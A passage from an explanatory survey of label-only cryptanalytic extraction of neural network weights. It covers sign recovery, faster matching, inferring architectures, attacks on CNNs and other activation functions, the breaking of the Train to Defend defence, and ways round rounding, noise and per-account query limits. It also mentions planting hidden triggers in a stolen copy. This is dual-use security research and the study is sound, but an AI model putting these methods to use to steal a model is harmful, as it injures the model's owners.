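| Second | (0, 1, 1) | 0.29 | (1, 3, 0) | 0.90 |

The cosines are larger on the active side. In a real network they can be positive or negative, and the contributions of other neurons obscure the difference, so the attacker compares the spread of the cosines on each side over about 50 dual points.

This simple version fails in deeper layers, because the earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others. Training also makes the weights of different neurons point in similar directions. Ito and colleagues correct for both effects before computing the cosines. With the corrections, their model gives a variance of about 1/r on the inactive side and

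1/r + (m / (m − r − 1)) · (1/a)

on the active side. Here r is the number of independent directions in which the attacker can move the layer's inputs, m is the number of other neurons in the layer, and a is the number of those that are active. For a layer of 128 neurons with r = a = 64, the variance on the active side is about three times as large.

The test used an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each. With 50 dual points per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, excluding persistent and dead neurons. The boundary walk had needed about 1,000 dual points per neuron in such layers, even with error-free normals.

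For the full extraction, they used smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They had to solve several further problems that don't arise when the attacker can look inside the network. For example, dual points of different neurons sometimes passed the matching test and produced a signature that belonged to no neuron. They rejected these false signatures by checking whether the boundary bends where such a neuron would switch. They also used the measured normals to correct wrong signs and cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights.

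Using only labels, the attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, in networks with up to 96 hidden neurons. Each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs. This is a weaker result than the tight error bounds for the two-neuron classifiers, since two networks can agree on labels while their outputs differ. Agreement on pictures of digits or clothes could also be higher or lower than on noise.

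### Progress on larger networks

Two other papers from 2026 improve single steps of the attack on larger networks. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang and colleagues also find signs by comparing the two normals at each dual point with the signature. They tested this method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. In the third to seventh layers, only about 53% of the boundary walk's votes were correct, so by the formula above, an attacker would need more than 2,500 votes per neuron to be 99% sure of a sign. With Normal Alignment, about 70% of the votes in the deep layers were correct.

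Tang and colleagues combined each method with a system of equations for the signs. With Normal Alignment, they recovered all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in an MNIST network. With the boundary walk, they recovered 469 and 296, respectively. Some of the wrong signs had high confidence, so an attacker would have to try up to 2^52 or 2^82 combinations to correct them. These tests covered only the signs. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier layers and the signatures, and for the CIFAR-10 network they computed the normals from its parameters.

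Zirui Chen and colleagues sped up the matching step, which Carlini and colleagues had left out of their running time. One of their methods estimates a neuron's signature from each dual point separately, then checks whether two estimates point in nearly the same or opposite directions. The original test has to analyse a large matrix for each pair of dual points. For 2,000 dual points, matching took about a minute with the new method, compared with an estimated 847 hours with the original test.

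Using only labels, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers of an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and 26 of the 64 in the third. The third layer alone took about 4.9 billion queries. They also tried a network of the same shape as the one with 832 neurons, but used gradients from inside the network to find the dual points. They estimate that matching 100,000 dual points for its first layer with the original test would take about 94 years on their computer, far longer than the weeks that Carlini and colleagues had expected for the whole task. Their method recovered that layer's signatures in 6.4 hours, and then 238 of the 256 in the second layer.

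## What does label-only extraction mean for protecting model weights?

Returning only labels no longer guarantees that the weights of a small ReLU network stay secret. By the end of 2026 researchers had also overcome other obstacles to extracting small networks, including undisclosed architectures, convolutional designs and different activation functions, although some of their attacks still need raw outputs.

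### What a thief gains from a copy

A thief with an equivalent copy can use it without paying the owner or sending any more queries. A copy extracted from labels alone gives the right classes but not necessarily the right confidence, because labels don't reveal the scale of the outputs. Suppose the victim's raw outputs for "dog" and "car" are 2 and 0. The usual conversion to probabilities makes "dog" 88% likely. If the copy's outputs are half as large, it gives 73%. Both models still choose "dog", so the difference doesn't matter to a thief who only wants labels.

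The copy also helps an attacker create adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify them. The attacker can work out the change in private on the copy, then use the result on the original. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) reports transfer rates of 95.8% and 96.7% using copied networks, nearly as good as having the original's weights.

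The danger to training data is less clear. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) list membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) among the attacks that extraction makes easier. According to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), some early extraction attacks leaked information about training data. The label-only attacks on ReLU networks have focused on recovering weights, so they provide little evidence of how much a copied network reveals about its training data.

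### Keeping the architecture secret

Most extraction attacks assume a known architecture. Owners rarely publish it, so keeping it secret looks like a cheap defence.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the depth and widths of fully connected ReLU networks along with the weights. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and continues the attack into the next layer each time. Suppose the layer has three neurons and the attacker guesses five. The next layer receives nothing from the two neurons that don't exist, so the weight lists recovered there end in two zeros. No such zeros appear if the attacker guesses three or fewer. Shen and colleagues ran complete attacks on a wide range of networks, but they used raw outputs rather than labels alone.

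In an extended version of their 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues suggested that an attacker with only labels could match dual points and count the neurons that emerge. If some dual points belonged to none of the layers recovered so far, the attacker could conclude that the network has more layers. Shen and colleagues class this as theoretical analysis, without an end-to-end experiment on a deep network.

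The evidence is stronger for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are common in image recognition. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) infer the architecture from the weights that an attacker recovers anyway. On a 32-by-32 image, a fully connected neuron normally has 1,024 nonzero weights, while a neuron with a 5-by-5 kernel has nonzero weights on only 25 pixels, in a square patch. The size of the patch gives the size of the kernel, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives how far the kernel moves at each step.

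These patterns are the same whether the attacker started from raw outputs or labels. In both settings, Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, with only a few additional queries. They tested small networks taken from earlier attacks on CNNs, and for networks of this kind, keeping the design secret adds very little protection.

### Attacks on convolutional networks

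Convolutional networks are easier to attack in one respect. Neurons that share a kernel have the same weights, so the attacker can combine dual points from different neurons.

Zirui Chen and colleagues used this to attack LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. Knowing the architecture but seeing only labels, they recovered both convolutional layers, which contain 2,550 kernel weights, in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. The largest error in any parameter was about 10⁻¹¹. They didn't extract the fully connected layers that follow. An earlier raw-output attack on the same design needed about 160 million queries. Withholding the scores was therefore a real but modest obstacle, since the attack took about thirteen times as many queries.

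This version of LeNet-5 uses max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) extracted complete networks that use average pooling instead, again from labels and with a known architecture. Their copies of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with the originals on 100% of predictions.

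Li and colleagues also tested watermarks, which an owner adds by training a network to give unusual answers to certain secret inputs. The owner can then try those inputs on a suspected copy. The extracted networks kept the watermarks, as expected of copies that compute the same function. A watermark can therefore help an owner prove theft but not prevent it. The team also found that a thief can add hidden triggers to the copy without erasing the watermark. Someone who gets the copy from the thief may then be running a sabotaged model that still carries the owner's watermark.

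### Other activation functions

PReLU, or parametric ReLU, multiplies a negative sum by a slope instead of replacing it with zero. With a slope of 0.25, a sum of −4 becomes −1. The neuron's output changes on both sides of zero, so an attacker can't find its sign by looking for the side where the output stops changing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, compared the network's linear formulas on the two sides of a critical point, which reveal the slope and the sign together. Their attack needed raw outputs or probability scores.

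Within months, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) extended label-only extraction to PReLU in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, and also studied several other activations, including Leaky ReLU and ELU. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, then removed two limits of the earlier PReLU attacks, which required slopes below 1 and didn't work on networks with expanding layers. Their attack uses a symmetry called flip-and-scaling. For example, a neuron with slope 2 computes the same function as one with the signs of its weights and bias reversed, a slope of 0.5, and its output multiplied by −2. They tested the attack on several hundred networks.

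Smooth activations such as GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid have no sharp corner for an attacker to find, but they are almost straight outside a narrow curved region. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026) presents an attack that recovers weights and biases by comparing the nearly straight pieces on either side of that region. The attack can also identify the activation function if the owner hasn't disclosed it. It uses higher-order derivatives of the output, which an attacker can't measure from labels. Withholding the scores may therefore still protect networks with GELU or SiLU, at least until someone finds a substitute for those derivatives.

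### Training neurons to look alike

Most of these obstacles were not designed as defences. Kurian and Aysu designed what they call the first defence specifically against cryptanalytic extraction. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, had already proposed inserting "parasitic" layers that complicate reverse-engineering but leave the predictions mostly unchanged.

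Kurian and Aysu change the training. They add a penalty for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer, so that training minimises

task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons switch at the same inputs, the attacker measures a mixture of their weights and can't separate them. Protecting the first layer should be enough, because the attack has to recover that layer before it can continue.

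Kurian and Aysu tested the defence against a raw-output attack that had extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours. The attack had not extracted the protected versions after 48 hours, and accuracy on MNIST changed by less than 1%. But a 48-hour test is weak evidence of security, and they acknowledge that the defence offers no theoretical improvement.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the attack had instead failed after measuring the neurons, when its software grouped the measurements by neuron. They changed the input in 1,571 directions around the critical points in six protected networks. With steps of up to about 0.00003, no change made two first-layer neurons switch together, so the attacker could still measure each neuron separately.

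The old rule treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed after rescaling. For a network with 784 inputs, ten matching weights were enough, however much the other 774 differed. In a smaller case where three matches were enough, the rule would merge neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 8). Wu and colleagues instead find the multiple of one list that comes closest to the other and measure the remaining difference. In this example, the difference is 31% of the length of the second list, so the neurons are clearly different. They also compare the biases, which separates neurons whose weights are nearly proportional.

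With this one change, recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues didn't extract complete networks, but if only the first layer is protected, the remaining layers should be no harder to extract than before.

Both tests used raw outputs. The label-only attack by Zirui Chen and colleagues has a fast matching method that searches for measurements pointing in nearly the same direction, and similar neurons might disrupt that too. Testing this would require a separate experiment, with an attacker who knows about the defence.

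### Rounding, noise and query limits

An owner who wants to return scores could round them. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student course report from MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested this on tiny networks. Rounding to 32 bits stopped the raw-output attack of 2020 in all nine trials and changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. The students then adapted the attack to use larger steps. On networks with 10 or 20 hidden neurons, the adapted attack succeeded in all six trials at 20 bits, five of six at 18 bits and one of six at 16 bits. They counted a copy as successful if its average relative error was below 50%, a generous standard.

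Rounding the scores more coarsely won't stop a label-only attack. A label is already about as coarse as an answer can be, and the attacker gets precision from the inputs, by locating the decision boundary to many decimal places. Limits on the inputs, the network's arithmetic or the number of queries could interfere with this, as could errors in the labels.

If a service accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, a binary search along one pixel ends after eight halvings, with an uncertainty of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2024 experiments located boundary points to within 10⁻¹² or better. At the coarser precision, the measured normals would contain large errors and small bends would be hard to detect. These difficulties follow from the attack's assumptions, but they don't prove that the service is safe, because an attacker could change many pixels at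 once to reach points much closer to the boundary.

Low-precision arithmetic raises a similar difficulty. The full label-only extraction by Ito and colleagues (2026) still assumes that the victim computes with high precision. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the existing attacks don't apply to larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit numbers. That conclusion also comes from the attacks' assumptions. When Noman and colleagues rounded only the weights to 16 bits and kept the rest of the computation precise, the 2020 attack still worked well.

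Coarse arithmetic can even help an attacker. Some systems compute on private data with fixed-point numbers, which wrap round like a car's odometer when they get too large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, used the resulting jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activations, at much lower precision than Asselineau and colleagues need. Ordinary 16-bit floating-point numbers don't wrap round, so the result doesn't show whether they offer protection.

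Adding random errors to the labels would probably force the attacker to make more queries but wouldn't stop the attack. If 1% of labels are wrong, about a third of 40-step binary searches contain at least one error. If the attacker sends each query three times and takes the majority label, the share falls to about one in eighty. A service could make repeated queries useless by always giving the same wrong label for the same input, but the attacker could then query nearby inputs instead. The owner's customers would also get wrong labels.

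Query limits look more useful, though Wu and colleagues explicitly left them out of their tests. At 100,000 queries a day per account, the attack on LeNet-5's convolutional layers would take 57 years with one account, but three weeks with a thousand. Extracting the two-neuron MNIST classifier from 2024 would take 13 days with one account. The owner would therefore have to link the accounts or recognise the queries, many of which lie unusually close to the decision boundary.

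### Side channels, stolen files and distillation

An attacker who can get physically close to the device can use a side-channel attack, which measures signals such as power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Coqueret and colleagues use these signals to split the network into linear parts, then apply cryptanalytic extraction to those parts. They copied a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, running on a microcontroller, and a shortened version of MobileNetv1, a compact image classifier. The copies gave the same predictions as the originals on 93.2% and 88.4% of inputs, respectively. These networks are larger than any that attackers have fully extracted from labels alone, but the copies are less faithful. Most users of an online service also can't measure the hardware it runs on.

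Stealing the weight file is simpler in principle than extracting the weights from labels. The thief gets every parameter exactly, whatever the network's architecture or size, and the measures discussed above do nothing to prevent it. Protection depends on ordinary computer security: who can read the file, where copies are stored and whether anyone would notice a large transfer.

Distillation, which trains a new network on the victim network's outputs, gives only an approximate copy, but the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture, submit unusual inputs or find critical points. An approximate copy may be enough for someone who wants a cheap model that does roughly the same job. Cryptanalytic extraction is worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker needs the exact function, for instance to find the victim network's rare mistakes.

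### Why these attacks don't reach language models

None of these attacks recovers the weights of a production language model, partly because such models are much larger than the networks attacked. Even the 1.7-million-parameter network that Coqueret and colleagues copied is almost 600 times smaller than a language model with one billion parameters, and many language models have far more.

The inputs also differ, because a binary search needs a point halfway between two inputs, and there is no text halfway between two words. The service turns each word or word fragment into a fixed list of numbers, which the user can't adjust slightly. The model's answers are also often random, since many services draw each next word from a probability distribution.

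A language model's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Unlike a ReLU network, the model therefore doesn't follow a single linear formula between critical points, so a bend in a flat boundary doesn't identify a neuron. Many language models also use smooth activations and low-precision arithmetic.

These obstacles may not be permanent. In September 2025, Kurian and Aysu wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated cryptanalytic attacks on CNNs or large language models, but within a year researchers had demonstrated one on CNNs. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on extracting softmax attention models, so cryptanalysts have begun to work on softmax attention too.
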